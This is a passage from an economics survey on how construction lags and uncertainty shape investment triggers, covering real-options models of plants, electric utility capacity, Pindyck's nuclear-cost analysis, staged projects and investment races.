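Higher volatility lowers β, which raises the trigger by putting more weight on low prices, where delay saves money. But higher volatility also increases M(P), which makes delay more expensive and lowers the trigger. If there is no lag, M(P) is today's margin, or zero if that margin is negative, so volatility cannot change it. If the firm has to keep producing, M(P) is P − w for any lag, and the trigger is the standard β/(β − 1) times the NPV threshold.

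With the costs and discount rate of Bar-Ilan and Strange's example, the condition gives these triggers:

| | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.10 | σ = 0.20 | σ = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must keep producing, any lag | 1.28 | 1.60 | 2.44 | 5.13 |
| Can stop and restart freely, no lag | 1.13 | 1.19 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Can stop and restart freely, six-year lag | 1.07 | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

The lag makes no difference to a firm that has to keep producing. The right to stop producing lowers the trigger even without a lag, but more uncertainty still raises the trigger. More uncertainty lowers the trigger only when the firm has both the lag and the right to stop. At a volatility of 0.20, such a firm should start building at a price of 0.93, which would not cover its operating costs today.

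This firm still gains by waiting. Under an NPV rule that included the right to stop producing, it would start at a price of about 0.2, far below the best trigger of 0.93. The mark-up is below 1 only because the usual NPV rule undervalues the plant by assuming the firm must produce forever.

The firm in Bar-Ilan and Strange's model has a less useful right because it loses the plant if it leaves, so it accepts somewhat negative margins before leaving. This is why its corrected entry trigger at a volatility of 0.20 is 1.145 rather than 0.93. The size of the reversal therefore depends heavily on the cost of re-entry.

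### Where the reversal holds and where it fades

The reversal disappears when the firm has no right to abandon the project. *Investment with an arithmetic process and lags* (Bar-Ilan, 2000) solves a simple version in which the uncertain quantity changes by random amounts instead of random percentages. The best plan for a firm that cannot abandon its project then does not depend on the length of the lag. *Explicit investment rules with time-to-build and uncertainty* (2014) has a similar result for additions to capacity. In one version of its model, higher volatility always delays investment, and by the same amount whatever the time to build.

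The lag also has to be long enough. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, modified the 1996 model so that it could be solved exactly. He found that when the lag is short, uncertainty only discourages investment, but when it is long enough, the relationship is an upside-down U. The working-paper version, *Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, specifies that this curve describes the profit level that triggers investment, which rises with uncertainty at first and then falls.

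The firm that can stop and restart freely follows the same pattern. With a six-year lag, its trigger is 1.025 without uncertainty, 1.07 at a volatility of 0.05 and 0.93 at 0.20. When volatility is low, the price rarely falls far below the operating cost, so the right to stop saves little.

Maoz also found that uncertainty speeds investment over a wider range when the lag is longer or when profit is more convex. Profit is convex if the firm gains more from a rise in price than it loses from an equal fall. The right to stop producing and the ability to hire more workers when the price is high both make profit convex. Like the other results, this one concerns the trigger, and a lower trigger does not guarantee earlier investment, because volatility also affects how long the price takes to reach it.

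The effect is also small for projects that are expensive to build, which may be its most important practical limit. Sødal calculated triggers for a firm that pays to construct a plant, pays again to start it up, and can mothball it for a yearly fee equal to a tenth of the operating cost. The calculation assumes a volatility of 0.20 and a discount rate of 5 per cent. If construction costs as much as one year's operation, a six-year lag lowers the building trigger from 1.60 to 1.26. If it costs as much as twenty years' operation, the lag lowers the trigger only from 3.66 to 3.60.

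In the cheap case, the firm should build at a price below 1.30, the price at which the owner of a mothballed plant would start production. The firm will therefore often mothball a brand-new plant, having built it early to be ready if the price rises.

A firm builds an expensive plant only when the price is far above the operating cost, so the right to stop is unlikely to matter. At a price of 100, an operating cost of 100 and a volatility of 0.20, the right to stop raises the expected margin six years ahead from 0 to 19. At a price of 360, it raises the margin from 260 to 260.1. Sødal also tried realistic figures for a medium-sized oil tanker, which costs about nine times as much to buy as to operate for a year. With a volatility of 0.15, a three-year lag lowers the entry trigger by 1.2 per cent. Projects that take very long to build tend to be expensive, so the conditions for a strong reversal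 seldom occur together.

Sarkar and Zhang (2013), in *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, find that sufficient reversibility, a high enough project growth rate, or both can overturn the usual results, in which longer lags and greater uncertainty each raise the trigger. Reversibility, like the right to stop, limits what the firm can lose. An exit cost increases what the firm can lose, and Sødal notes that it raises the entry trigger.

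Price growth affects the response to the lag more directly. If a price of 100 grows by 3 per cent a year, it will be about 120 after six years. A firm that pays for its plant on completion should therefore start at a lower price when the lag is longer, even if it can never stop producing. *Explicit investment rules with time-to-build and uncertainty* likewise finds that a longer lag hastens investment when expected growth is large, but delays it when the lag is already long.

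The firm may also be able to drop the project before the plant is ready. Gauthier and Morellec (2000), in *Investment under uncertainty with implementation delay*, treat this as an option created by the delay and calculate its value for investors with more or less freedom to do so. The option is worthless in the 1996 model because the firm owes the full entry cost whatever happens. It has value when stopping early saves money, as when a builder can suspend work between payments.

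*Entry and exit decision problem with implementation delay* (Costeniuc, Schnetzer and Taschini, 2008) applies a type of lag called a Parisian delay to both entry and exit. The name comes from options whose payoff depends on a price staying beyond a set level for long enough. Here, the firm uses the delay to check that market conditions remain favourable.

Al-Foraih and colleagues think such a rule would suit commodities whose prices return to a normal level, because a firm should not commit as soon as a temporary peak reaches the trigger. They also solved the 1996 model for a price of this kind. With a six-year lag, both triggers fall as volatility rises. Varying the lag from zero to ten years changes them little. This is a weak test of mean reversion because the price in their example returns to normal so slowly that half of any deviation would remain after 69 years.

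Some lags make investors more hesitant. In *The impact of delivery lags on irreversible investment under uncertainty* (2002), Alvarez and Keppo let the lag depend on the revenue the investor faces, to represent imperfections in the supply of equipment. They find that this slows investment markedly. A boom that fills the shipyards' order books fits their description. A ship ordered when freight rates are high arrives late, and the owner may miss the profits that make early building worthwhile in Bar-Ilan and Strange's model, where the firm always knows when its plant will be ready.

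The type of uncertainty also matters. In all these models the firm knows the odds, but Delaney's *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty* studies an investor who does not know them and dislikes not knowing. Earlier work had found that this kind of uncertainty lowers the investment threshold. Delaney finds that a delay reverses the effect when the uncertainty is great enough, so the investor waits longer. This is probably because an investor who plans for the worst expects conditions to deteriorate throughout the building period, and so to be worse at completion when the lag is longer.

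Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, find that a long lag can make uncertainty speed up investment even by a firm that must serve its customers and so cannot drop unprofitable output. They study an electric utility, for which running short of capacity is costly.

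## Capacity that must be ready when demand arrives

If demand outgrows an electric utility's plants, the utility must buy power from its neighbours or leave customers short, because a new plant takes years to build. The 2002 model by Bar-Ilan and colleagues is built around this risk. Their conclusion that uncertainty can bring investment forward comes partly from a mathematical shortcut. Uncertainty can make a utility with a long construction lag build sooner, but only if a shortage costs much more than they assumed.

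### Paying for idle and missing capacity

The utility in the model sells something it cannot store, does not use its price to manage demand, and has to serve whatever demand turns up. It decides only when to order capacity and how much. Let y be its spare capacity, meaning installed capacity minus current demand. Its yearly cost of being out of balance is

f(y) = q·y when y is positive, and f(y) = −p·y when y is negative.

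An idle kilowatt costs q a year, mainly in maintenance, and a missing kilowatt costs p. A new plant of size x costs k + c·x. The utility pays when it orders, waits T years for delivery, and then owns the plant forever.

Demand grows by g a year on average, with random shocks. The volatility σ measures the spread of demand growth over one year, in megawatts (MW) rather than as a percentage as in the earlier models. Over t years the spread is σ√t.

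The fixed cost k makes it wasteful to build many small plants, so the utility orders capacity in large amounts. Its best policy is a trigger-and-target rule from inventory theory. When its capacity, measured relative to current demand, falls to a trigger s, the utility orders enough to bring capacity up to a target S. A lower trigger here means later investment, whereas in the models with a price trigger, a higher trigger does. Since demand grows by g a year, lowering the trigger by g postpones the next plant by a year on average.

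### Why only committed capacity matters

Bar-Ilan and colleagues prove that, even with a construction lag, the utility needs to track only its committed capacity, which is the capacity in use plus the capacity under construction. It does not need a record of each plant under construction and its opening date.

Suppose that two utilities face the same demand and that plants take eight years to build. One has 12,000 MW in use and nothing under construction, while the other has 10,000 MW in use and 2,000 MW on order. A plant ordered today will open in eight years, and by then both utilities will have 12,000 MW without it, so they should make the same decision about whether to order one. The second utility may do worse until then, but a plant ordered now would open too late to help.

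The proof splits future costs at date T. Costs before T depend only on past orders and demand, so they don't affect the decision. Costs after T depend on demand and total committed capacity, because every plant now under construction will have opened by then. The problem is therefore the same as the one without a lag, except that committed capacity replaces installed capacity and the expected yearly cost T years ahead replaces the yearly cost.

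The theorem holds only if the utility cannot change course during the lag. If it could halt construction, committed capacity would be only an upper limit on its future capacity, and if it could raise prices to curb demand, the theorem would fail. Xu, Zhang and Zhang (2016), in *Instantaneous Control of Brownian Motion with a Positive Lead Time*, study a store whose owner can remove stock at once but must wait for additions. Removals during the wait change how much stock will be there when an order arrives, so the owner must track the whole delivery schedule. A random building time causes a similar problem. *Explicit investment rules with time-to-build and uncertainty* remarks that there seems to be no straightforward way to define committed capacity in that case, though *Inventory Management with Stochastic Lead Times* gives the minimal conditions under which a single number is still enough.

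### One year to build, or eight

Bar-Ilan and colleagues chose numbers typical of power generation. Capacity costs $1,000 per kilowatt, plus a fixed $100 million per plant. Each kilowatt of shortage costs $250 a year, and each idle kilowatt costs $100 a year. Demand grows by 350 MW a year, the average at British Columbia's electricity company, and the interest rate is 5 per cent.

If a plant takes one year to build, uncertainty delays investment, as it usually does. Raising σ from 10 to 450 MW lowers the trigger from about −70 to −440 MW, so the utility waits until it is well short of capacity before it orders. The next plant starts about a year later on average and is larger, at 1,270 MW instead of 920 MW. The gap between orders grows from 2.6 to 3.6 years.

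With eight years to build, which the authors consider conservative for the industry, the same rise in σ has almost no effect. It moves the midpoint between trigger and target up by 22 MW, or about three weeks of demand growth. The utility starts very slightly sooner and builds very slightly smaller plants. In the 2015 version of *Explicit investment rules with time-to-build and uncertainty*, the trigger moves by 1 per cent when uncertainty is multiplied by five.

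Bar-Ilan and colleagues explain the difference by the risks the utility faces. Without a lag, it can add capacity the moment demand rises, so spare capacity never falls below the trigger. But spare capacity can grow without limit, because demand may slump and the utility cannot undo its investment. Greater uncertainty therefore raises only the risk of idle plants, and the utility responds by waiting. With a lag, demand can also outgrow capacity while a plant is under construction. Greater uncertainty then gives the utility reasons to order both later and sooner, and these largely offset each other.

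### When uncertainty seems to drop out

The offset looks exact when the utility does not discount the future. Bar-Ilan and colleagues find that, for any lag above a critical length, the trigger and target are

s = gT − √(2gkq/(p(p + q))) and S = gT + √(2gkp/(q(p + q))).

Neither formula contains σ, so the utility follows the same plan it would if it knew demand in advance. Economists call this certainty equivalence. In the example, the utility times its order so that the plant is due when capacity is 283 MW short. The plant adds 990 MW, which leaves 707 MW to spare. The shortage just before the plant opens and the idle capacity just after each cost $71 million a year.

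The critical length is √(2kq/(gp(p + q))), which is 0.81 years in the example. It rises as shortages become cheaper, to 1.69 years if a missing kilowatt costs $100 a year, the same as an idle one, and to 7.21 years if it costs $10, though most power plants would still qualify.

This result implies that, for any lag above 0.81 years, the average yearly cost under the best plan does not depend on the lag, so the utility would pay nothing to cut its building time from eight years to one. That should raise doubts, because demand can be forecast much more accurately one year ahead than eight years ahead, and better forecasts should save money.

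### The forecast errors they left out

The problem lies in how Bar-Ilan and colleagues calculate the expected cost of being out of balance during the lag, a step they call straightforward. A footnote shows that they base it on expected spare capacity. This would be correct if the cost followed a single straight line, but it follows two that meet at zero, so the cost of the average outcome is lower than the average cost.

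When σ is 450 MW, the standard deviation of demand growth over eight years is 450·√8, or about 1,270 MW, which is more than a whole plant. If the utility expects to have exactly the right capacity eight years from now, the shortcut puts its cost in that year at zero. The expected cost is actually about $178 million, because the utility will almost certainly have too much capacity or too little.

The exact calculation keeps the theorem on committed capacity and the trigger-and-target rule. If X is committed capacity minus current demand, the relevant yearly cost is

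G(X) = E[f(X − gT + σ√T·Z)],

where Z is a standard normal variable and E stands for the average over its possible values. This agrees with the published results when σ is close to zero. It also roughly confirms the case of a one-year lag, where raising σ to 450 MW lowers the trigger by about 390 MW instead of 370.

With an eight-year lag, raising σ from 10 to 450 MW lowers the trigger by about 670 MW, delays the next plant by 1.9 years, and increases the best plant size from about 1,090 to 1,850 MW. Uncertainty thus delays investment more with the long lag than with the short one.

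Certainty equivalence also fails without discounting, although it nearly holds for timing. Uncertainty lowers the trigger by only about 60 MW, or two months of growth, but increases the plant size from 990 to about 1,690 MW. It raises the average yearly cost by about $115 million, compared with the $30 million that Bar-Ilan and colleagues report.

### If a surplus is as bad as a shortage

In the 2014 preprint of *Explicit investment rules with time-to-build and uncertainty*, René Aïd, Salvatore Federico, Huyên Pham and Bertrand Villeneuve avoid the problem by using a smoother cost, a loss proportional to the square of the gap between capacity and demand. They derive this loss from the combined surplus of consumers and producers in a market whose price responds to scarcity. There is no fixed cost per plant, so the utility adds capacity in small amounts.

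Their rule is that committed capacity should never fall below the demand expected when a new plant would open, minus two corrections. The first allows for paying now for a benefit that comes later. They call the second a precautionary bias, and it measures how far uncertainty holds investment back. When demand follows the same kind of random path as in the utility model, the minimum committed capacity is

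d + gT − c′·r·e^(rT) − (√(g² + 2rσ²) − g)/(2r),

where d is current demand and c′ is the unit cost of capacity, scaled by how strongly the price responds to scarcity. The last term is the precautionary bias. It contains no T, which is why uncertainty causes the same delay for every lag.

Aïd and colleagues therefore disagree with the utility model about the direction of uncertainty's effect when lags are long, and about whether the lag changes the effect at all. They attribute the difference to their formula's separate terms for the lag and for uncertainty, but the underlying reason is their squared loss. With a squared loss, certainty equivalence holds for the forecast errors that build up during the lag: they add the same amount to the expected loss however much capacity the utility has ordered, so they cannot affect its decision. Uncertainty matters only because the utility cannot get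 rid of capacity once it has built it. When the loss consists of two straight lines instead, forecast errors do affect the decision.

They also conclude that building time matters far more than uncertainty, but the figures they compare have different units. In their example, demand grows by 300 MW a year and the interest rate is 8 per cent. Committed capacity rises by roughly 300 MW for each additional year of building time and falls by roughly 1 MW for each additional MW of volatility, σ. Lengthening building time from one year to eight adds about 2,100 MW, nearly all of it the growth in demand that the utility expects over the extra seven years. Doubling σ from 300 to 600 MW subtracts about 380 MW, which is a smaller effect but still delays investment by more than a year.

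The pattern is similar if shocks to demand are percentages instead of fixed amounts. With 3 per cent growth and 8 per cent interest, and ignoring the correction for paying early, committed capacity should be at least 95 per cent of expected demand on completion when volatility is 6 per cent, and at least 88 per cent when it is 10 per cent. These shares are the same for every lag.

A long lag does remove almost all of the effect of uncertainty when demand tends to return quickly to a known level. The 2015 version gives the example of a country that uses 10 gigawatts (GW) and is heading for a long-run level of 20 GW. If demand closes the gap quickly, a utility with an eight-year lag should commit to roughly the long-run level at once. Today's shocks will have faded before any new plant opens, so their size makes almost no difference to the plan. If demand approaches the long-run level slowly,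 current conditions still help predict demand when a plant opens, and the utility builds up capacity more gradually.

### How much a shortage has to cost

The argument that utilities should hurry because they fear shortages depends on p, the cost of a missing kilowatt. If p is too low, the utility never builds. A kilowatt of capacity costs $1,000, and the utility gives up $50 of interest a year on that money. So p must exceed $50 if there is no lag, and about $75 if the lag is eight years, because the utility then pays eight years before the plant can prevent any shortage.

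The same delay reduces the benefit of avoiding a shortage. At 5 per cent interest, a $250 shortage cost eight years from now is worth $168 today. Subtracting the $50 of interest leaves a gain of $118 from a kilowatt that turns out to be needed. An idle kilowatt costs $67 in discounted maintenance plus the same $50, or $117. In the example, the two mistakes cost almost the same, although a shortage looks much worse in the undiscounted figures of $250 and $100. The utility has no reason to lean towards excess capacity, and the usual reason to wait prevails.

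Higher shortage costs change the balance. The exact calculation gives these triggers for an eight-year lag, in MW of committed capacity above current demand:

| Shortage cost ($ per kW a year) | Trigger, σ near 0 | Trigger, σ = 450 MW | Effect of uncertainty on the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2,230 | 1,560 | 1.9 years later |
| 500 | 2,520 | 2,450 | 0.2 years later |
| 600 | 2,570 | 2,640 | 0.2 years earlier |
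| 1,000 | 2,660 | 3,120 | 1.3 years earlier |

At this level of uncertainty, the effect changes sign when a missing kilowatt costs about $550 a year. That is more than twice the figure Bar-Ilan and colleagues used and more than five times the cost of an idle kilowatt. Above $550, the utility orders early in case its forecast is too low.

Whether real utilities are above that level depends on what they can do in a shortage. The $250 comes from a survey of 1986 and 1987, which found that utilities typically paid $200 to $300 per kilowatt to avoid peak demand. That price applies when others have power to sell or customers will accept payment to use less. A utility without these options, or one whose neighbours run short at the same time, faces a higher cost, and a shortage that causes irreparable harm would cost even more.

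## Learning by building, unknown completion dates and rivals

In the utility model, as in those before it, investors learn about demand whether or not they are building. Other information, such as how hard a tunnel is to dig, comes only from doing the work, so an investor who needs it gains nothing by waiting. Unknown completion dates and competing investors also change the comparison between starting and waiting, though not always in favour of starting.

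### What only the work reveals

Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, distinguishes two reasons why a builder may not know what a project will cost. Technical uncertainty is about how much time, effort and material the job needs, which the firm learns only as it builds. Input-cost uncertainty is about wages, prices and regulations, which change whether or not the firm is building.

Suppose the first phase of a project costs $1. There is an even chance that this finishes the project, and otherwise the firm needs a second phase costing $4. The finished project is worth $2.80. If the firm commits to finishing, the expected cost is $3, so the NPV is −$0.20. But the firm can do the first phase and quit if a second is needed. That plan always costs $1 and brings in $2.80 half the time, so it is worth $0.40.

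Now suppose the uncertainty is about prices. The project is worth $3.20 and costs $3 today, but next year it will cost either $2 or $4 with equal chances. Ignoring interest, starting today gains $0.20, while waiting and building only if the cost falls to $2 gains $0.60 on average.

Roberts and Weitzman had made the first argument in 1981, in a model where each stage of spending lowers both the expected cost of finishing and the uncertainty about it. According to Pindyck, they found that the early stages can be worth paying for even when the whole project has a negative NPV. Weitzman and two colleagues then applied the model to demonstration plants for synthetic fuels and concluded that learning about costs could justify building them. The argument holds only if whoever pays can see what the work has revealed. MacKie-Mason later extended the model to managers who know more about costs than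 their investors, and found that such projects often end too early.

### A ceiling on the cost still to come

In Pindyck's full model the value V of the finished project is known, and the uncertain quantity is K, the expected cost of finishing it. The firm spends at a rate I of up to k a year, and K changes according to

dK = −I dt + ν√(IK) dz + γK dw.

The terms dz and dw are independent random shocks. The dz term represents technical surprises, which occur only while the firm is spending, and dw represents changes in input costs, which continue even when it spends nothing. If there is only technical uncertainty, the standard deviation of the total cost is ν/√(2 − ν²) times the expected cost.

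The firm should build at full speed while K is below a ceiling K\*, and stop when K is above it. If F(K) is the worth of the project to the firm, the ceiling is the point where

−F_K + ½ν²K·F_KK = 1.

The left side is the benefit of spending one more dollar. The first term is progress towards completion, and the second is the value of learning more about the cost while the firm can still quit. Without technical uncertainty, the second term disappears and the condition becomes F_K = −1.

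For a project worth $10 million, with spending of up to $2 million a year and 5 per cent interest, Pindyck's ceilings are as follows, in millions:

| Technical uncertainty (standard deviation of total cost) | γ = 0 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 6.6 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| 22% | 9.4 | 6.9 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| 47% | 10.7 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| 100% | 13.8 | 10.2 | 7.6 | 4.4 |

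The mark-up is the NPV ceiling, 8.9, divided by the best ceiling. Technical uncertainty alone lowers the mark-up below 1, to 0.83 when the standard deviation is 47 per cent. Input-cost volatility of 0.2 alone raises it to 1.80. When both are present, input-cost volatility has the larger effect. Even at a volatility of 0.1, the standard deviation from technical causes has to reach about 70 per cent of the expected cost before the two effects cancel.

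Technical uncertainty strengthens the case for starting early because the firm learns by spending in steps, but the gain from learning depends little on how long the steps take. If the interest rate is zero or building is very fast, the ceiling under technical uncertainty is (1 + ½ν²)V, which is 1.5 times the NPV ceiling when the standard deviation is 100 per cent. In the table, where the project takes more than four years, the ratio is 1.54.

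### Nuclear plants in 1982

Pindyck applied the rule to American nuclear plants at the end of 1982, three years after the Three Mile Island accident, when utilities were deciding whether to continue with plants whose costs had been climbing. Finished capacity was worth about $2,000 per kilowatt. On average, utilities expected it to cost $1,435 per kilowatt and a plant to take about ten years to build.

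He estimated technical uncertainty from cost differences between plants that their size, region and builder could not explain, which gave a standard deviation of 17 to 46 per cent. The average estimate also moved from year to year, mostly because regulators kept changing the rules, and from this he took an input-cost volatility of 0.07 to 0.20. The ceilings, in dollars per kilowatt, are:

| Input-cost volatility | No technical uncertainty | 17% | 46% |
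|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,550 | 1,609 | 1,881 |
| 0.07 | 1,251 | 1,260 | 1,293 |
| 0.20 | 867 | 871 | 887 |

The average plant is worth building only if input costs are steady. If their volatility is 0.20, a utility should have stopped work on an average plant that was less than 40 per cent complete. Pindyck takes this as support for the cancellations of the time. The rule supports cancelling Marble Hill in Indiana, which was 35 per cent complete, but not Zimmer, which was more than 90 per cent complete, unless finishing Zimmer would have cost far more than usual. The rule assumes that stopping is free and that the utility could resume later.

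A bigger problem is that the equation gives input costs no upward trend. Pindyck's volatility estimates of 0.07 and 0.20 come with trends of 11 and 5 per cent a year respectively. If costs rise that fast, waiting makes the plant much more expensive to build. Adding the trends to a version of the model with instant building cuts the mark-up from 1.26 to 1.02 at the lower volatility and from 1.93 to 1.41 at the higher one. With these mark-ups, the average plant would roughly pass at the lower volatility and still fail at the higher one.

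In Pindyck's calculations, the construction lag also has little effect on the mark-up when the news comes from outside. With a volatility of 0.07 and technical uncertainty of 17 per cent, the ceiling is $1,397 if the plant takes about five years to build, $1,260 if it takes ten and $1,154 if it takes fifteen. The NPV ceilings fall almost in proportion, from $1,740 to $1,554 and $1,411, so the mark-up only falls from 1.25 to 1.23 and 1.22.

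### Research spending in recessions

In their conference paper *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, Crouzet and Eberly (2026) use Pindyck's model to ask why research spending falls less than other investment in recessions, when uncertainty tends to rise. They give each project an index of R&D intensity, from 0 if all its uncertainty comes from outside the project to 1 if only doing the work can resolve it. Greater uncertainty lowers the cost ceiling for projects near 0 and raises it for projects near 1, and the two effects cancel at some point in between.

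Crouzet and Eberly show that a firm facing only outside uncertainty and a zero interest rate would never build, because it could wait for the cost to drift towards zero. If instead all the uncertainty is technical, the firm learns nothing while it pauses, so pausing amounts to abandoning the project.

Crouzet and Eberly's numerical example is odd. The project is worth 10 and the firm can spend only 0.1 a year, so projects near the calculated ceilings would take between 15 and 45 years. The evidence from recessions is also indirect. In quarterly American data, the correlation with the cyclical part of private output is 0.45 for R&D and 0.73 for equipment and buildings. Crouzet and Eberly say only that their mechanism could account for the gap, and they cite earlier explanations based on adjustment costs and on the changing cost of diverting resources to research.

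Technical risk is also hard to hedge, which matters to an owner who dislikes risk. In Delaney's model, a risk-averse manager who cannot hedge part of the cost risk starts the project earlier if that part is small and later if it is large.

### A cheap first stage

A first stage can be worth starting early even if the firm learns nothing from it. In *A model of sequential investment*, the uncertainty is about the product's price, which the firm would learn whether or not it invested. Starting early shortens the remaining wait if the price turns out to be good.

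A simplified version shows when this is enough to put the first-stage trigger below the second. Let the first stage cost c₁ and take T₁ years, and let the second cost c₂ and take T₂ years. The firm pays for each stage at its start and can pause between them for as long as it likes. The value V of the finished project follows a geometric Brownian motion. The decision about the second stage is then the ordinary one with a lag, and its trigger is

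V₂\* = β/(β − 1) · c₂ · e^(δT₂).

The first-stage trigger V₁\* is the project value at which a call option on the project, with an exercise price of V₂\* and T₁ years to run, is worth (c₁/c₂)·V₂\*. The option is worth more when volatility is higher and, up to a point, when it has longer to run. The firm will therefore start at a lower V if the first stage is cheap, the project is uncertain and the stage takes a long time.

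Suppose the first stage costs 5 per cent as much as the second, the second takes three years, r is 0.02 and δ is 0.06. The mark-up compares the first-stage trigger with the NPV trigger for a firm that has to pay for both stages:

| Length of first stage | V₁\*/V₂\*, σ = 0.20 | Mark-up, σ = 0.20 | V₁\*/V₂\*, σ = 0.40 | Mark-up, σ = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.98 | 1.28 | 0.79 | 1.84 |
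| 3 years | 0.92 | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.32 |
| 6 years | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

If the firm had to complete both stages, the mark-up would be 1.43 at the lower volatility and 2.54 at the higher one, regardless of the lag. If it can pause, six years of cheap preliminary work eliminate the premium for waiting. Of the features in this section, the option to pause most strengthens the claim that lags reduce the value of waiting.

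This result depends heavily on the first stage being cheap. If volatility is 0.20 and the first stage takes three years and costs 20 per cent as much as the second, the first-stage trigger is 26 per cent above the second-stage trigger, and the mark-up is 1.32.

### Not knowing when it will be finished

In the models so far, the builder knows how long the work takes if he doesn't stop. In practice, many projects run late. According to one count cited in *Time-to-Build, Regulation, and Investment* (Jeon, 2024), manufacturers expected to make 837 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine in 2020 but made less than 4 per cent of them.

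Jeon proves that, without regulation, an uncertain building time always leads a firm to invest sooner than a certain one with the same average. This is because the discount factor, e^(−δT), flattens as the building time T grows, so finishing four years early adds more value than finishing four years late removes. With δ at 0.06, a project that takes either two or ten years with equal chances is worth 0.718 of V on average, while one that takes exactly six is worth 0.698.

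The effect is small for short lags. If completion is equally likely at every moment and takes six years on average, the trigger is 5 per cent lower than with a fixed six years. With an average of twelve years, it is 16 per cent lower than with a fixed twelve. If the firm averages the discount factor correctly, the NPV trigger falls by the same percentages, so uncertain building time makes the project more attractive but leaves the mark-up over the NPV trigger unchanged.

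Jeon's result also depends on the delay being unrelated to the market and doing no more harm than its length implies. In Alvarez and Keppo's model, the lag grows with demand, so the investor waits longer. A utility that must meet demand by a given date loses more from a late plant than it gains from an early one.

When regulation delays sales, a building lag can lead a firm to invest earlier. Suppose the law bans sales of a new product, such as rides in driverless taxis, for a known number of years. A firm that could build instantly would never invest before the ban ended, but a firm with a lag may start during the ban so that it finishes as the ban lifts. Jeon finds that a lag can bring investment forward in this case even if the firm cannot abandon the project. A ban shorter than the building time does not affect the firm's decision.

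### Not knowing the odds

Jeon's firm at least knows the probabilities. In Delaney's study of Knightian uncertainty, where the investor does not, she plans for the worst growth rate she considers possible, µ − σκ. The number κ measures how little she trusts her estimate µ. If she pays the cost I when the project is finished, her trigger is

V\* = β/(β − 1) · I · e^((σκ − µ)T),

with β calculated from the pessimistic growth rate. Delaney uses a cost of 100, growth of 10 per cent, a discount rate of 20 per cent and a volatility of 0.20, which gives these triggers:

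| | κ = 0 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth she plans for | 10% | 0% | −10% |
| Trigger with no lag | 235 | 137 | 116 |
| Trigger with a five-year lag | 142 | 137 | 191 |
| Mark-up, with or without the lag | 2.35 | 1.37 | 1.16 |

Without a lag, distrust makes her invest sooner, because she expects little growth and so sees little point in holding on to the right to invest. With a five-year lag, enough distrust makes her invest later.

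The last row shows that this reversal comes from the investor's break-even value, not from the value of waiting. Her break-even value rises with the lag because she has to allow for five bad years, while distrust lowers the mark-up by the same amount whatever the lag. Delaney's result therefore does not change the claim about lags and the mark-up, although in practice a distrustful investor with a long project will start late.

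The result also depends on what the worst case is. Delaney's investor receives a single payment. Earlier studies that she cites found that when a project pays a continuing income, distrust can delay investment even without a lag. A utility whose worst case was a surge in demand would have a reason to order sooner.

### Racing a rival

A firm that waits may lose the opportunity to a rival. Mason and Weeds (2003), in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, study two identical firms that can each make one irreversible investment, with no lag. The second firm to invest chooses its trigger, the profit level at which it invests, in the usual way. The first can't wait for the profit level that suits it best, because the other firm would invest just before it. One of them therefore invests as soon as leading is worth as much as following.

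In one example, the interest rate is 5 per cent, volatility is 0.20, expected growth is zero, and the second firm's arrival halves the first one's profit. A firm with no rival would wait until its yearly profit was 1.86 times the NPV threshold. Competition removes most of the first firm's reason to wait, so it invests at 1.26 times that threshold, and the second firm invests at 3.73 times.

Mason and Weeds find that greater uncertainty can lower the first firm's trigger if the second firm's arrival raises the first one's profit, as when a second shop draws more customers to a street. They suggest that an increase of about 6 per cent is enough, but that figure assumes a volatility of 0.02. At a volatility of 0.20, the same calculation gives about 46 per cent, and few rivals would raise the first firm's profit by that much.

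Adding the same lag for both firms would not change these ratios if each could see the other start. Every payoff would move back by T years, and the first firm would still have the market to itself for as long as before. The lag would therefore not change how much rivalry reduces the value of waiting. A race does not always make firms invest sooner, however. In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000), two firms compete for a single patent, and according to Jeon, an unknown discovery date can delay investment there despite the prize for being first.

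### Results that arrive late

Lags do give investors a reason to hold back when they cannot yet see the results of one another's work. A new drug, for example, typically takes 7.3 years from its first human trial to approval. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) models a stream of investors who each get one chance to back a risky technology that may not work at all. If it works, each unit invested produces a success at rate λ, but everyone learns the outcome only T years later. The first success wins a prize of 1 and ends the race.

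An investor has to consider both whether the technology works and whether an earlier investment, still awaiting its result, will win first. If p is the probability that the technology works and S is the total invested over the last T years, investing pays only if

p·e^(−λS) > (α/λ)·e^(rT),

where α is the cost per unit. Without a lag, S is zero, and everyone invests until failures have pushed p down to the threshold. With a lag, S builds up and can stop investment while p is still high.

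In one of Klein and colleagues' examples, α is 0.2, λ is 0.7, the lag is one year, and people initially think the technology has a 40 per cent chance of working. Everyone invests for the first 0.48 years. Then nobody invests until the first results come in, when investment resumes at a lower level. These breaks recur every year and take up 52 per cent of the time. With a two-year lag they would take up 76 per cent. If the initial chance is 90 per cent, a one-year lag causes no breaks, because investors are confident enough to accept the risk of being too late.

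The pattern persists under some changes to the model. If investors don't know the exact lag, they still pause when it is long enough, but only a limited number of times. If investors can choose when to invest and the lag is long, they invest in bursts, one lag apart, until they become too pessimistic to continue.

This weakens the claim that lags reduce the value of waiting, and rivalry is only part of the reason. Klein and colleagues also consider a single agency that pays for all the work and collects the prize. It too slows its investment and then speeds up again, because money spent while results are pending may duplicate a success that is already on its way. If no success comes, the agency invests the same total as the rivals would, but less of it at the beginning. Pindyck's builder could learn by building because he saw the result of the first phase before he paid for the second.

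## What data on real projects show

The models assume that building time and volatility are known, but in real projects neither is. Studies of real projects often conflate three questions: whether uncertainty delays investment on average, whether it delays slow projects less or even speeds them up, and whether it slows construction that has already begun. The evidence is most limited for slow projects, where the theory of lags makes its most distinctive prediction.

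### How long building takes

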